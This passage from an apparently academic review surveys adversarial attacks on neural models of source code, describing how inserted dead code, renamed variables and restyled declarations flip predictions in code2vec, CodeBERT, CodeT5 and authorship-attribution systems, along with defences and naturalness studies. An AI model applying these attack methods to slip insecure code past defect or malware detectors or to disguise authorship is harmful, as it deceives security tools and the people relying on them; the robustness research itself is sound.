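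Forcing a particular wrong answer was much harder. The researchers drew ten target names at random from those common in the training data. With an unused variable, the search produced the target name on an average of 17% of methods. The rate was 77% for `mergeFrom`, 22% for `run` and 20% for `remove`, but less than 14% for each of the other seven, including under 2% for `value`. A malware author would not face this difficulty, because a detector with two labels has only one possible wrong answer.

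An attacker does not always need gradients. Yefet and colleagues also chose names for the unused variable by counting which variable names occur disproportionately often in training methods with the target name. With the top names from that count, the model predicted `run` for 37% of methods, well above the rate for the gradient search, and `mergeFrom` for 71%. This also supports the surface-text view, since a statistical association between a variable name and a method name was enough to move the model's prediction to the target. Giving the unused variable the target name itself, or one of the names closest to it in the model's vector space, almost never worked.

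The same study attacked two graph networks, but only by renaming, so its dead-code results apply to code2vec alone.

### Defences and their cost in accuracy

Yefet and colleagues then tried to protect code2vec. Some of their defences process the program before it reaches an already trained model, and others require new training. The F1 scores below are for unattacked programs.

| Defence | F1 without attack | Answers kept, unused variable | Answers kept, renaming |
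|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Hide all variable names from the trained model | 80.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Train a new model without variable names | 90.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier detection | 97.9 | 96.7% | 74.4% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 99.3% | 68.8% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 31.1% | 13.6% |
| Limit the vocabulary to 10,000 names | 92.7 | 31.1% | 6.6% |

*Outlier detection* compares each variable name's vector with the average vector of the other names and literal values in the method. If the largest distance exceeds a threshold, the defence replaces that name with an "unknown" symbol. It should catch a name like `upperhexdigits` in a sorting method. Whoever runs the model can choose the threshold, and a lower one stops more attacks but also hides more legitimate names.

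*Adversarial training* adds a second loss for each training example, which the researchers computed on a copy of the program after one step of the attack. This made training about three times slower. In *adversarial fine-tuning*, they first trained the model normally, then trained it for a single pass on edited copies only. This reduced accuracy more than adversarial training did and gave far less protection.

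The F1 column probably overstates how much retraining hurts performance. Yefet and colleagues tested only on methods that the original model had named correctly, so that model automatically scores 100 and no other model can score higher. The test leaves out any methods that only a retrained model names correctly. Even an undefended model that they retrained with a vocabulary of 100,000 names scored only 99.0.

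The protection figures also have weaknesses. Yefet and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model but not the outlier detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could restrict the search to names below the threshold, and might do much better. Even without that knowledge, the targeted dead-code attack for the name `load` succeeded on about 15% of methods with the detector in place, compared with 13% without it. Hiding variable names is completely effective only at preventing the attacker from choosing a name. The extra declaration still adds paths to the syntax tree, which can change the model's answer.

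### Choosing the place as well as the text

DAMP searches only for a name, while *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also searches for a place to put it. The paper's model was a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads a function as a series of tokens and writes the function's name one word at a time.

They describe a program $P$ as a series of $n$ sites where an edit could go. The variable $z_i$ is 1 if the attacker edits site $i$ and 0 if not, and the vector $u_i$ selects one token from the vocabulary for that site. The edited program is

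$$P' = (1 - z) \cdot P + z \cdot u, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k$$

where $k$ limits the number of edited sites. In one example, a three-line function with two local variables has five sites: the two variables, which the attacker could rename, and three gaps where a print statement would fit.

Yes-or-no choices have no useful gradient, so Srikant and colleagues let $z$ and $u$ take any value between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient and, after each step, move to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints. Their best method alternates between improving the choice of sites with the tokens fixed and improving the tokens with the sites fixed. At the end, it treats the final values as probabilities and samples an edit from them. They found that the loss varies erratically with small changes in the edit, which makes gradients misleading, so they also tried *smoothing*, which averages the loss over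 ten slightly shifted versions of $u$.

These are the success rates on 2,800 Python functions that the model had originally named perfectly:

| Place and text of the edit | One site | Five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Both random | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random place, searched text | 19.9% | 37.5% |
| Both searched | 23.2% | 43.5% |
| Both searched, with smoothing | 30.3% | 51.7% |

Searching for the best place to edit raised the success rate by about three percentage points when the attacker could edit one site, and by about six with five sites. The choice of text mattered much more, and the smoothing applied only to the text. In Java, the best method succeeded 29.1% of the time with one site and 40.5% with five. Adding more sites helped less and less, and the success rate in Python was about 60% with 20 sites.

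These rates measure the share of correct words in the predicted names that became wrong, not the share of programs, so they are not comparable with the 78% for code2vec. They also don't isolate the effect of dead code, because the search could choose among six kinds of edit. One inserts a print statement, one inserts a dead statement behind an `if` condition, and four replace existing names or true/false values. Srikant and colleagues published no result for insertion alone. When they repeated the experiment without print statements, success fell from 30.3% to 26.5% at one site and from 51.7% to 51.2% at five, but it is unknown how much of the remaining success came from dead code.

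The zero result for random edits is hard to reconcile with the other studies. Rabin and colleagues found that one random line made about 15% of code2vec's correct answers wrong, so it would be surprising if random edits at five sites had no such effect on a different model. Srikant and colleagues considered only functions that the model had named perfectly, which may be easy ones, but the 15% also refers to answers that were exactly right. The gap between random and searched edits is real in both studies, but its size in Srikant and colleagues' study should be treated with some caution.

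### An attack that needs only the answers

Users often reach pretrained transformers only through a query interface. Na, Choi and Lee (2023), in *DIP*, designed a black-box attack for this situation that uses nothing but dead code. It puts a piece of some other program inside a string that nothing reads, as in `String out_2 = "r = new BufferedReader(...)";`. The attack has four steps:

1. Rank the places in the program where a line could go. DIP inserts ten "unknown" tokens at each place and measures how far this moves the program's vector in a general copy of CodeBERT, which need not be the model under attack.
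2. Draw 30 other programs at random and sort them so that the least similar comes first.
3. From each of these, take the statement containing the token to which CodeBERT gives most attention, and turn it into an unused string.
4. Insert the strings one at a time, in every place if necessary, until the target model gives a wrong answer.

Na and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on three tasks each and attacked all nine models. Their attack had an average success rate of 43.9%. Two earlier attacks that rename variables averaged 25.1% and 34.1%, and needed four to five times as many queries when they succeeded.

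This average uses a different denominator from the attack success rate defined earlier. Na and colleagues divided by all test programs, including those the model had already got wrong. The fourth column below divides each published rate by the model's accuracy to estimate the share of originally correct answers that the attack broke.

| Task | Model | Published success rate | Share of correct answers broken (estimate) | Queries per success |
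|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 46.7% | 48% | 20 |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 36.6% | 37% | 78 |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 31.8% | 33% | 38 |
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 44.6% | 70% | 48 |
| Defect detection | GraphCodeBERT | 49.7% | 77% | 71 |
| Defect detection | CodeT5 | 49.7% | 78% | 61 |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 31.1% | 38% | 300 |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 61.4% | 76% | 293 |
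| Authorship attribution | CodeT5 | 43.9% | 51% | 47 |

On this basis the average rises to about 57%, and defect detection becomes the most fragile task by a wide margin. The defect detectors were also the weakest models, with accuracies of 63% to 64% on a question with two possible answers. Many of their correct answers may have been so marginal that a small edit could reverse them.

The defect-detection figures also combine two kinds of error, insecure code that the model classifies as safe after the edit and safe code that it classifies as insecure. Only the first kind helps the attacker Du and colleagues describe, and Na and colleagues don't report the two separately.

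To find out which parts of the attack mattered, Na and colleagues replaced one part at a time with a random choice and attacked the CodeBERT clone detector again:

| Version | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 46.7% | 19.9 |
| Other programs not sorted by dissimilarity | 45.2% | 26.0 |
| Random places | 46.7% | 29.6 |
| Random statements | 47.0% | 110.3 |

They describe every part of the attack as very effective, but the parts only made it faster. With random places or random statements, the attack succeeded just as often but took longer. This is almost inevitable for places, because an attack that tries every place if necessary will reach the same edits in any order. The result for statements is more informative, because it means that lines copied at random from other programs did as well as carefully chosen ones once the attacker had tried enough of them.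 Nobody tested a version with all three parts random.

Developing edits against one model and using them on another worked better here than it had for Yefet and colleagues. Edits that fooled one clone detector also fooled a second in 13% to 31% of cases, depending on the pair.

It is less clear whether such a line would reach the model before being removed. The inserted text averaged about 12% of the length of the original program, and a string full of unrelated Java would look odd to anyone reading the file. Du and colleagues compared five attacks, most of which rename variables, and found that none combined a high success rate with few queries and natural-looking code. Some researchers have put less weight on appearance. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023), for instance, is designed for more complex edits instead.

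A defender could also delete unused variables automatically. Yefet et al. and Na et al. object that no tool can find all dead code. This is true in general but hardly applies to the edits they tested, because ordinary liveness analysis finds local variables that are never read. Na et al. add that an attacker could make the variable look global, which would make deleting it risky. An attacker could also hide code behind a condition that tools fail to recognise as always false. Neither study measured how well the search works when it has to use such dead code.

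All the models in these experiments are several generations behind current language models. Code2vec dates from 2018, and CodeT5, the newest, dates from 2021.

### What many tries do to a success rate

Repeated attempts can turn a small chance per edit into a high success rate. If each edit has an independent 2% chance of making a correct answer wrong, the chance that at least one of thirty edits succeeds is about 45%, since $1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$. Thirty is the number of strings DIP tries in each place. Du and colleagues allowed up to 500 candidates per program for an attack that mixes dead code with seven other kinds of edit. At the same 2% chance per try, 500 tries would succeed on almost every program. A model that gives the right answer after 98% of harmless edits can therefore appear in a results table as 45% broken or almost completely broken, depending only on how many edits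 the attack tries.

The same calculation helps to reconcile two results for code2vec. Yefet and colleagues broke 45% of its correct answers with random names, three times the 15% that Rabin and colleagues broke with a random string. But Yefet and colleagues tried up to six names per method, and if the tries were independent, a chance of about 9.5% per name would be enough to produce their 45%. The two studies inserted different lines in different places, so there is no reason to expect an exact match, but they may well describe much the same behaviour.

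Working backwards from a success rate to the effect of a typical edit is harder, because programs differ. Suppose that trying 30 random edits breaks 45% of programs. Every program might have the same 2% chance of failing at each edit, or 45% of programs might fail at every edit and the rest at none. In the second case, a single random edit would also break 45% of programs, more than 20 times as many as in the first. When a gradient guides the search, the success rate doesn't set even a lower limit on how often a typical edit breaks a program, since the search may find an edit that random choice would hit once in a million tries.

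DIP's results suggest that programs differ a good deal in how easily inserted strings change the model's prediction. If each string had a 2% chance of success on every program, going from 30 strings to 100 would raise the success rate from 45% to 87%. Na and colleagues found that it hardly rose after 30. Apparently, the attack succeeded within a few tries on some programs and failed with every string on others. In clone detection, this may be because text from an unrelated program can easily make two matching pieces of code look different but is unlikely to make two different pieces look alike. Pairs that the model correctly classifies as different may therefore be nearly immune.

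A successful search shows that a working edit exists for that program and can be found within a certain number of tries, so a high success rate is good evidence of a weakness. A low success rate is poor evidence of safety, because a longer search might find edits that a shorter one missed. For example, code2vec kept 21.8% of its correct answers against DAMP's six names, but a longer search might have broken some of those too.

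The best evidence of models' typical behaviour comes from edits chosen without a search. Na and colleagues ran one such test, inserting a fixed piece of English text instead of code from other programs. It succeeded on 0.1% of programs, whereas ten consecutive tokens of code succeeded on 42.7% and ten scattered tokens on 21.1%. Na and colleagues suggest that models cope with English because it is common inside strings. The kind of text clearly mattered, so the mere presence of extra tokens was not what misled these models, though it may have misled NeuralCodeSum. But part of the gap between 0.1% and 42.7% comes from the number of tries, because the English text was a single candidate and the attacks with code could draw on 30 different programs.

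## The view that the edits test unfamiliar input, not understanding

Na and colleagues hid fragments of unrelated Java inside unused strings, and Yefet and colleagues declared a variable called `upperhexdigits` in a sorting method. Few programmers would write either line. The edits changed the models' answers, but that may be weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary code. There are three arguments for this view: that the edited programs are unlike the training data, that names and leftover code are legitimate evidence of what a program is for, and that dead code misleads people too.

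### Edited programs and the training data

Training adjusts a model to do well, on average, on code that people have written. Two models could give the same answers on all such code and differ only on programs with a random string inserted. Their training scores would be identical, so training would not favour the model that ignores the string. A wrong answer after the edit may then show only that the edited program is unlike the training data, a mismatch researchers call distribution shift. It would be weak evidence of how often the model fails on real work.

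Du and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar input may explain why one of the attacks they compared succeeded so often. The two most successful attacks produced the code least similar to the original, while the two that stayed closest to it succeeded less often. But similarity to the original is only a rough guide to whether anyone would write the resulting code.

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) had four programmers read edited versions of 100 short C functions and rate, from 1 to 5, whether each new variable name looked natural and preserved the original meaning. An older attack, which picks names at random from a fixed list and in one function renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, scored about 2 (the paper gives both 1.86 and 2.18). The paper's own attack, ALERT, uses a pretrained model to suggest names that fit the context, such as `queue`,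 and scored 3.95.

ALERT still turned between 8% and 77% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model and task, so an attack can succeed without unnatural names. In that experiment, Yang and colleagues compared ALERT with an attack that also drew on the natural names, so the results don't show how much unnatural names would have added. The results also cover only renaming. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, a 2023 paper, used the same rating procedure to compare three attacks, again with four raters.

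Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, covered more kinds of edit. They interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what "naturalness" meant for an edit. Based on the interviews, they defined an edit as unnatural if it makes the code harder to read or breaks its coding conventions. Ten developers then rated 1,098 edits to 220 buggy Java programs, with five judging each edit. At least four of the five called 58% of the edits natural and 19% unnatural. The raters split three to two on the remaining 22%.

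Agreement between raters was only fair, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Edits that restructure whole statements, such as swapping the two branches of an `if`, had the highest share rated unnatural, at more than 60%. Edits within expressions, a group that included merging two declarations into one, had the lowest, at 7%.

Neither of the two main rating studies tested whether inserted dead code looks unnatural, so there is no figure for it. Le-Cong and colleagues left out the unused string that Rabin and colleagues had inserted, because they wanted only edits that touch the faulty lines. The claim that dead code looks unnatural is still plausible for many of the lines inserted in these experiments.

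Their results do show how much naturalness matters for other edits. They ran seven program-repair tools on the original and edited programs and recorded whether repair quality changed between wrong, "plausible" (passing the tests but still incorrect), and correct. This measure is stricter than the prediction change rate because it ignores a switch from one wrong repair to another.

| Raters' verdict | Share of edits | Share of changes in repair quality |
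|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58.4% | 52.4% |
| Unnatural | 19.5% | 24.6% |
| Divided | 22.1% | about 23% |

Dividing the second column by the first suggests that an unnatural edit was about 1.4 times as likely as a natural one to change the result. Some of that difference may come from the kind of edit, since the unnatural ones more often rearranged whole statements. Even with natural edits alone, repair quality changed for 9% to 29% of bugs, depending on the tool, and every tool did better on some bugs and worse on others. Unfamiliarity accounts for only a modest part of the problem.

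### Measuring unfamiliarity

Human ratings are a stand-in here. The argument is about what is unusual for the model, and one can estimate that with a language model $M$ that gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a program $c$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the cross-entropy is the average surprise per token:

$$H_M(c) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_M(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

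A lower average surprise per token means more predictable code. This measure works badly on edited programs because a small edit hardly moves the average. Suppose a function has 100 tokens with an average surprise of 1, and someone inserts a five-token declaration with an average surprise of 5. The new average is $(100 + 25)/105 \approx 1.19$. An unedited function with an average of 1.5 still scores as less natural than the edited one. Le-Cong and colleagues found correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between the scores of original and edited programs. The edits that people had called natural scored slightly worse than the unnatural ones.

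They therefore measured the relative change, $(H_M(c') - H_M(c))/H_M(c)$, where $c'$ is the edited program. With Code Llama as the language model, the unnatural edit scored higher in 70% of pairs containing one natural and one unnatural edit, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Human judgments of unnaturalness evidently overlap with low probability under a language model, but not closely enough for one measure to replace the other.

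### How common real dead code is

One reply to the distribution-shift argument is that programmers often leave dead code in both full applications and contest entries. In *A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code*, Romano, Vendome and colleagues examined 35 open-source Java applications with graphical interfaces and found uncalled methods in 32 of them. In the median application, these made up 12% of all methods.

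This reply works only for the kind of dead code that people leave behind. Romano and colleagues also interviewed six software professionals, who described keeping old versions of code in case they needed them again, or writing code before it was needed. One had just written a routine for the following year's television sets. Such code has some connection with the program around it, whereas `String label = "done";` at a random point in `countEven` has none. That line may therefore be unfamiliar even to a model trained on millions of unused variables.

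In the example of two models that agree on all ordinary code, the inserted string changes only one model's answer. Distribution shift explains why training failed to correct that model, but an irrelevant line still affects its answer. The surface-text view and the unfamiliar-input view are therefore compatible in many cases. They conflict only if the model normally works out what a program does and the strange line disrupts that process, as an upside-down page would disrupt a fluent reader.

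### Names and leftover code as evidence

Human readers pay attention to names because programmers choose them to explain the code. Yang and colleagues draw on an account in which source code is written both for a machine, which needs only the operations, and for a human reader, who also relies on names and conventions. If a model's task is to guess the name that a programmer chose, it would lose useful evidence by ignoring names and conventions.

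This applies even to a variable that the program never reads. The variable need not have caused the programmer to choose a particular method name, because both can reflect the same purpose. Suppose a method's code makes `getTotal` four times as likely a name as `getTax`, and the method also contains an unused variable called `taxRate`. If, among real methods with otherwise similar code, such a variable appears in 10% of those named `getTax` and 1% of those named `getTotal`, Bayes' rule gives

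$$\frac{P(\text{getTotal} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{getTax} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{0.01}{0.10} = 0.4$$

With these invented numbers, `getTax` is the better guess. The variable may be left over from an earlier version of the method, or the programmer may have copied the code from a tax calculation. But if an experimenter inserted `taxRate` at random, it is equally likely under both names, and the odds should stay at four to one. A model trained only on real programs has seen no examples of this kind of insertion, so it makes an inference that is sound for its training data but wrong for the test.

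Something similar can happen in defect detection. Le-Cong and colleagues cite a finding by Ray and colleagues that buggy code is less predictable than the same code after repair. An odd line is therefore some evidence of a bug, as is a variable that a programmer computed and then forgot to check. A detector that rates code as more likely to be buggy after someone inserts such a line or variable may be using a pattern that usually helps, although it would still be wrong to report a bug that isn't there.

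Names matter most when part of the program is missing. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) distinguishes self-contained code, which includes every definition needed to interpret it, from code that refers to something outside the excerpt. If a function calls `isValid(order)` and `isValid` is defined elsewhere, the name `isValid` is among the few clues to what the missing function does, but it can't establish what that function returns.

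In output prediction on a self-contained program, by contrast, the correct answer does not depend on the names. For the list 2, 4, 5, 8, `countEven` returns 3 whether its counter is called `count`, `total` or `banana`. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, use this task as a proxy for understanding code, and run each edited program on the original input to check that the output has not changed. A model may still use a helpful name as a shortcut, but if an irrelevant name leads it to answer 4, nobody can defend that answer as a reasonable guess about what the programmer meant. Some recent language models lose accuracy on this task after such edits, so the argument from evidence cannot explain every failure.

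### Dead code and human programmers

The remaining argument is that models and people should be judged by the same standard. If dead code leads people to misread programs and nobody concludes that they can't program, the same mistake in a model should not count as proof that it doesn't understand code.

Romano and colleagues ran four experiments with 83 students in Italy and the United States. In each, they gave one group an application with its original dead methods and classes, and another group a copy with these removed. In three of the experiments, students answered five open questions about unfamiliar code, such as what kinds of user could buy drinks through a small coffee-sales program. They could use a standard programming environment, including its debugger, and had no time limit. An earlier paper, *Are Unreachable Methods Harmful?* (Romano, Vendome and colleagues, 2016), covers only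 the first experiment.

The table gives the average results without and with dead code. The score is the mean F1 over the five questions, so partly correct answers earn some credit.

| Students and application | Group sizes | Minutes | Score | Fully correct answers | Cliff's δ for score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 undergraduates, 1,291 lines | 20 / 27 | 35 / 34 | 0.85 / 0.74 | 68% / 55% | −0.52 |
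| 19 graduates, 42,357 lines | 9 / 10 | 87 / 83 | 0.66 / 0.41 | 51% / 20% | −0.77 |
| 11 mixed, 42,357 lines | 5 / 6 | 56 / 48 | 0.56 / 0.29 | 48% / 13% | −0.57 |

Cliff's δ compares every student in one group with every student in the other. Here it is the share of pairs in which the student with dead code scored higher, minus the share in which that student scored lower. By the usual convention, all three effects are large. The confidence intervals for the two smaller experiments include zero, but the effect on the scores is clear when all three experiments are analyzed together (p < 0.0001).

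In these experiments, students made more mistakes on programs that contained dead code. They also finished slightly sooner, but the difference in time was not statistically significant. These results count against the view that dead code makes models wrong but only slows people down.

A better reply is that the students faced a different kind of dead code, made up of whole methods and classes. Romano and colleagues also wrote questions related to that code. In a drawing program they used for the fourth experiment, for example, the class for a dot contains methods called `rescaleX` and `rescaleY`, which look as if they resize the dot but never run. A programmer searching for the code that resizes dots could easily mistake them for it. An unused string added to a nine-line function doesn't mislead a reader in this way. Even in the larger application used for the comprehension questions, dead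 code significantly lowered the scores on only three of the five questions.

The effect also seems to depend on the task. After answering their questions, the 47 undergraduates made five changes to the coffee program. Dead code made almost no difference, with 54% of the changes correct without it and 53% with it. Romano and colleagues suggest this is because the students had by then become familiar with the code. In the fourth experiment, six students changed the drawing program without doing a comprehension exercise first. The averages were 42% without dead code and 33% with it, but this is weak evidence because each group had only three students. One student spent an entire change request editing a method that never runs.

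Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, point out that the results of code comprehension studies often contradict each other, and that most of these studies rely on students, short artificial programs and small samples. Romano and colleagues did not use artificial programs, but they still relied on students.

*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) compared a language model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, with programmers' brain activity on short pieces of code containing patterns known to confuse programmers. On the confusing code, higher perplexity went with a stronger brain response of a kind associated with confusion. This suggests that people and models have trouble with some of the same code, but high perplexity does not necessarily mean a wrong answer, and the experiment did not test dead code.

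The consistency argument does correct an overly strong conclusion. Dror Feitelson, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes how researchers usually test comprehension by designing a task that requires understanding and treating success as a sign of it. A single failure is much weaker evidence that understanding is absent, in both students and models. But the consistency argument is not a good defense of a model that fails on edits no programmer would notice. To settle that point, researchers would have to give people and models the same small edits and the same questions.

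### Edits that would separate the explanations

An inserted line does several things at once. It makes the program longer, moves later code, adds something unusual, and may contain a word that suggests a particular answer. An experimenter can separate these effects by inserting different lines at the same place in the same programs. For `countEven`, the lines could be:

| Inserted line | What it adds |
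|---|---|
| `// int temp = 0;` | Extra text in a comment, which the program ignores |
| `int temp = 0;` | Dead code with a common, neutral name |
| `int xqv7 = 0;` | Dead code with an unfamiliar, neutral name |
| `int sum = 0;` | Dead code with a common name that suggests a different purpose |
| `int size = values.length;` | Dead code that a programmer might plausibly leave behind |
| `int size = -values.length;` | Nearly the same dead code, but with no plausible purpose |

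Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model changes its answer on 3% of programs after the comment, 5% after `temp`, 9% after `xqv7` and 14% after `sum`. Length alone could explain about three points, and turning the comment into code would add two. Compared with `temp`, the unfamiliar name would add four points and the suggestive name nine. Most of the sensitivity would come from what the name suggests, and much less from its strangeness. Comparing the last two lines would test unnaturalness without changing any of the words.

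A language model may give different answers to the same program on repeated runs, so the experimenter should also run the unedited program twice. The comment works as a control only for models that read text as a sequence. A syntax-tree model would pass automatically, because a parser normally discards comments before the model receives the program. Length should be measured in tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that CodeBERT splits a name such as `index2dict` into three pieces, and an invented name may similarly use more tokens than `temp`. The experimenter has to choose every line before seeing the model's response, because searching for lines that change the response would favour whichever kind offered more chances to succeed.

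Researchers already use parts of this design. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) includes a tool that fills a useless loop or `if` statement with code from neighbouring lines, so the words are familiar even if the construction is odd. It also renames variables, using a name suggested by CodeBERT, the neutral `VAR_0`, or a random string of letters and digits. Spiess and colleagues replace names with ones drawn from 50 large Python projects, choosing common names more often, which makes the new names familiar but usually irrelevant. The same choices would work for naming an unused variable. Asgari and colleagues list comment edits and measurements of naturalness among the things the field still needs.

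Researchers would learn most from these controls by applying them to both method naming and output prediction. If adding `int sum = 0;` to `countEven` changes the predicted name to `sumEven`, the model could be making a reasonable inference from a misleading clue. In output prediction, the correct answer for 2, 4, 5, 8 is still 3. If the model answers 14, the sum of the even numbers, the unused variable's name has probably led it to the wrong calculation. If the name `xqv7` causes just as many errors, and the wrong answers follow no pattern, unfamiliar input is the more likely cause.

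## Removing unused variables and changing declaration style, and when such edits are not neutral

Inserting a line adds new words to a program, and any of them may mislead a model. Removing an unused variable adds no words, and splitting a declaration, such as changing `int count = 0;` to `int count; count = 0;`, only repeats a name already in the program. If a model changes its answer after either edit, new words can't have misled it.

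Another possible explanation is that the removed variable's name was a useful clue, like `taxRate` in the earlier example. Both edits also change the structure that the model works with. In a method with 20 leaves, deleting a declaration with three of them removes 54 of code2vec's 190 possible paths, and the remaining paths share the attention that the deleted ones received. Splitting a declaration in the same method adds one leaf and 20 paths. Unfamiliarity is a less likely cause than it was for the inserted strings, because programmers use both declaration styles and many ordinary functions have no unused variables.

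These edits are therefore a cleaner test than insertion, but far fewer experiments include them. Most of those experiments combine the results for a group of edits into a single figure.

### Pooled results for transformers

Wang and Christodorescu's study of algorithm classification is a partial exception. It gives separate figures for dead-code elimination, but a compiler's dead-code elimination can delete more than unused variables.

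In *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict the next token of a program, to find the function that matches an English description, and to write such descriptions. They then applied 32 edits in five families. Removing unused variables is in the family of insertions and deletions, along with adding unrelated code, adding or deleting comments, and importing unneeded libraries. Separating a variable's declaration from its initialization is in a family of ten statement rewrites, which also includes changing `i++` to `i = i + 1`.

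The table gives the relative change in score for Java. Some models take the program as input in the form of a plain sequence of tokens, and others take a sequence made from its syntax tree.

| Task | Insertions and deletions, plain tokens | Insertions and deletions, syntax tree | Statement rewrites, plain tokens | Statement rewrites, syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | −10.6% | −3.3% | −1.7% | −0.6% |
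| Search | −26.8% | −4.4% | +0.3% | 0.0% |
| Description | −5.3% | −6.5% | −0.4% | +1.1% |

Only the insertion of unrelated code has its own result, so the figures don't establish that removing a variable does a lot of damage or that splitting a declaration does none. In Java search, inserting unrelated code lowered the plain-token model's score by 43% at the front of a function, 25% in the middle and 16% at the end. Insertions could therefore account for the whole drop in their family of edits, and removing unused variables may have had no effect.

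The evidence on splitting declarations is slightly better. If the ten rewrites had equal weight, a 20% drop from one of them would lower the family's average by two points, which is more than any of the drops in the table for statement rewrites. Splitting therefore probably did little harm to the average score, unless another rewrite offset it. Many individual answers could still have changed, some for the better and some for the worse, without changing the average, and Li, Qi and colleagues do not report how many did. They applied these edits only to Java, so their Python results have no bearing on declaration style.

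### Attacks on authorship attribution

Declaration style has mattered most in attacks on authorship attribution. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) collected 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers who had solved the same eight problems in Google's Code Jam contest. They rebuilt two attribution systems. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and uses vocabulary and syntax. The other is a recurrent neural network that uses only vocabulary. The random forest identified the right programmer for 90.4% of files, and the recurrent network did so for 88.4%.

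The attacker can submit any program and see the score that the system gives each programmer. Hill climbing, which applies whichever single edit most improves the score, works badly here because one edit often leaves the score unchanged. Quiring and colleagues instead used Monte-Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. Each node of the search tree is a version of the program, and each branch is an edit. The search repeats these steps:

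1. Choose a node, alternating between those with high average scores, those with few visits and those with widely varying scores.
2. From that node, generate random sequences of up to five edits.
3. Submit the program at the end of each sequence to the attribution system.
4. Record the resulting score at every node on the way back to the original program.

After a set number of rounds, the attack keeps whichever first edit has the highest average score and starts a new search from there. It stops when the system attributes the code to the wrong programmer or further searching brings no improvement.

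The attack changed about 99% of the correct attributions, leaving both systems with an accuracy of about 1%. In most cases it added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. In a harder version, the attacker had to make the system attribute the code to a specific other programmer. This succeeded in 77% of attempts against the random forest and 81% against the neural network when the attacker had two sample files by that programmer.

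Four of the 36 edits available to the attack are relevant here. Two remove uncalled functions and unused global variables, and two move a loop variable's declaration into or out of the loop statement. Quiring and colleagues group these with ten other declaration edits, such as replacing `int` with `long`, and report only the group's total. In the impersonation experiment, the group made up 14% of the edits used against the random forest and 18% of those used against the neural network, so the four edits together made up at most those shares. Edits that draw on sample code, for instance to copy the target's variable names, made up 38% and 48%. Quiring and colleagues give no breakdown for the experiment that cut accuracy to 1%.

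In one published example, to make one contestant's program look like another's, the attack introduced a new name for a type, turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, moved a loop variable's declaration onto its own line, and replaced the C++ output commands with C ones. The second contestant's own solution, which the attacker never saw, also declares each loop counter before its loop. But the attribution changed after all four edits, so the example doesn't show what moving the declaration contributed.

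Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *RoPGen*, designed a faster attack that does not consult the attribution system. They describe a programmer's style by 23 attributes, three of which concern declarations:

- whether local variables appear at the top of their block or where the program first uses them;
- whether a variable gets its first value in the same statement as its declaration;
- whether several variables of the same type share one statement.

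The attack imitates another programmer by comparing the attributes of the attacker's program with those of the target's programs and rewriting the ones that differ. To hide the real author, it imitates a programmer whose style requires extensive changes. The attack took about 1.5 seconds per program, compared with 40 minutes for the tree search.

The hiding attack changed an average of 68% of the correct attributions in tests on four collections of C, C++ and Java code and two neural networks, one of which represents programs as code2vec does. Giving each attribute a random new value instead changed 55%. Neither attack used the model's responses to choose its edits, so long searches alone do not explain the fragility. However, both attacks change many coding habits at once, a much heavier intervention than splitting one declaration.

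Li, Chen and colleagues break the edits down by attribute only for the collection of Java contest programs, and only in a chart. The placement of local declarations was among the six attributes that the attack changed most often, but the other two declaration attributes were not. Because the attack usually changed several attributes in the same program, the chart doesn't show which changes caused a misattribution.

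### When style is the evidence

Editing declaration style changes the evidence of who wrote a program, even though the author is the same. If one programmer usually writes `int a; a = 1;` and another usually writes `int a = 1;`, rewriting the first form as the second makes the program look more like the second programmer's work. A model that ignored this difference would pass a metamorphic test but be worse at identifying authors.

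Quiring and colleagues measured this kind of loss for layout. A classifier that used only features such as indentation and brackets identified 27.5% of the programmers from their original files. After an automatic formatter gave every file the same layout, the classifier identified 4.5%. Random guessing among the 204 programmers would be right about 0.5% of the time.

We can still reasonably expect a model not to give one habit too much weight. Suppose programmer A splits declarations in 90% of files and B in 10%, and everything else in a file favours A by 50 to 1. With a split declaration, the odds for A are $50 \times 9 = 450$ to 1. If someone merges the declaration, the odds fall to $50 / 9$, or about 5.6 to 1. The model should still answer A, though with less confidence. Its answer should change only if the rest of the file favours A by less than 9 to 1.

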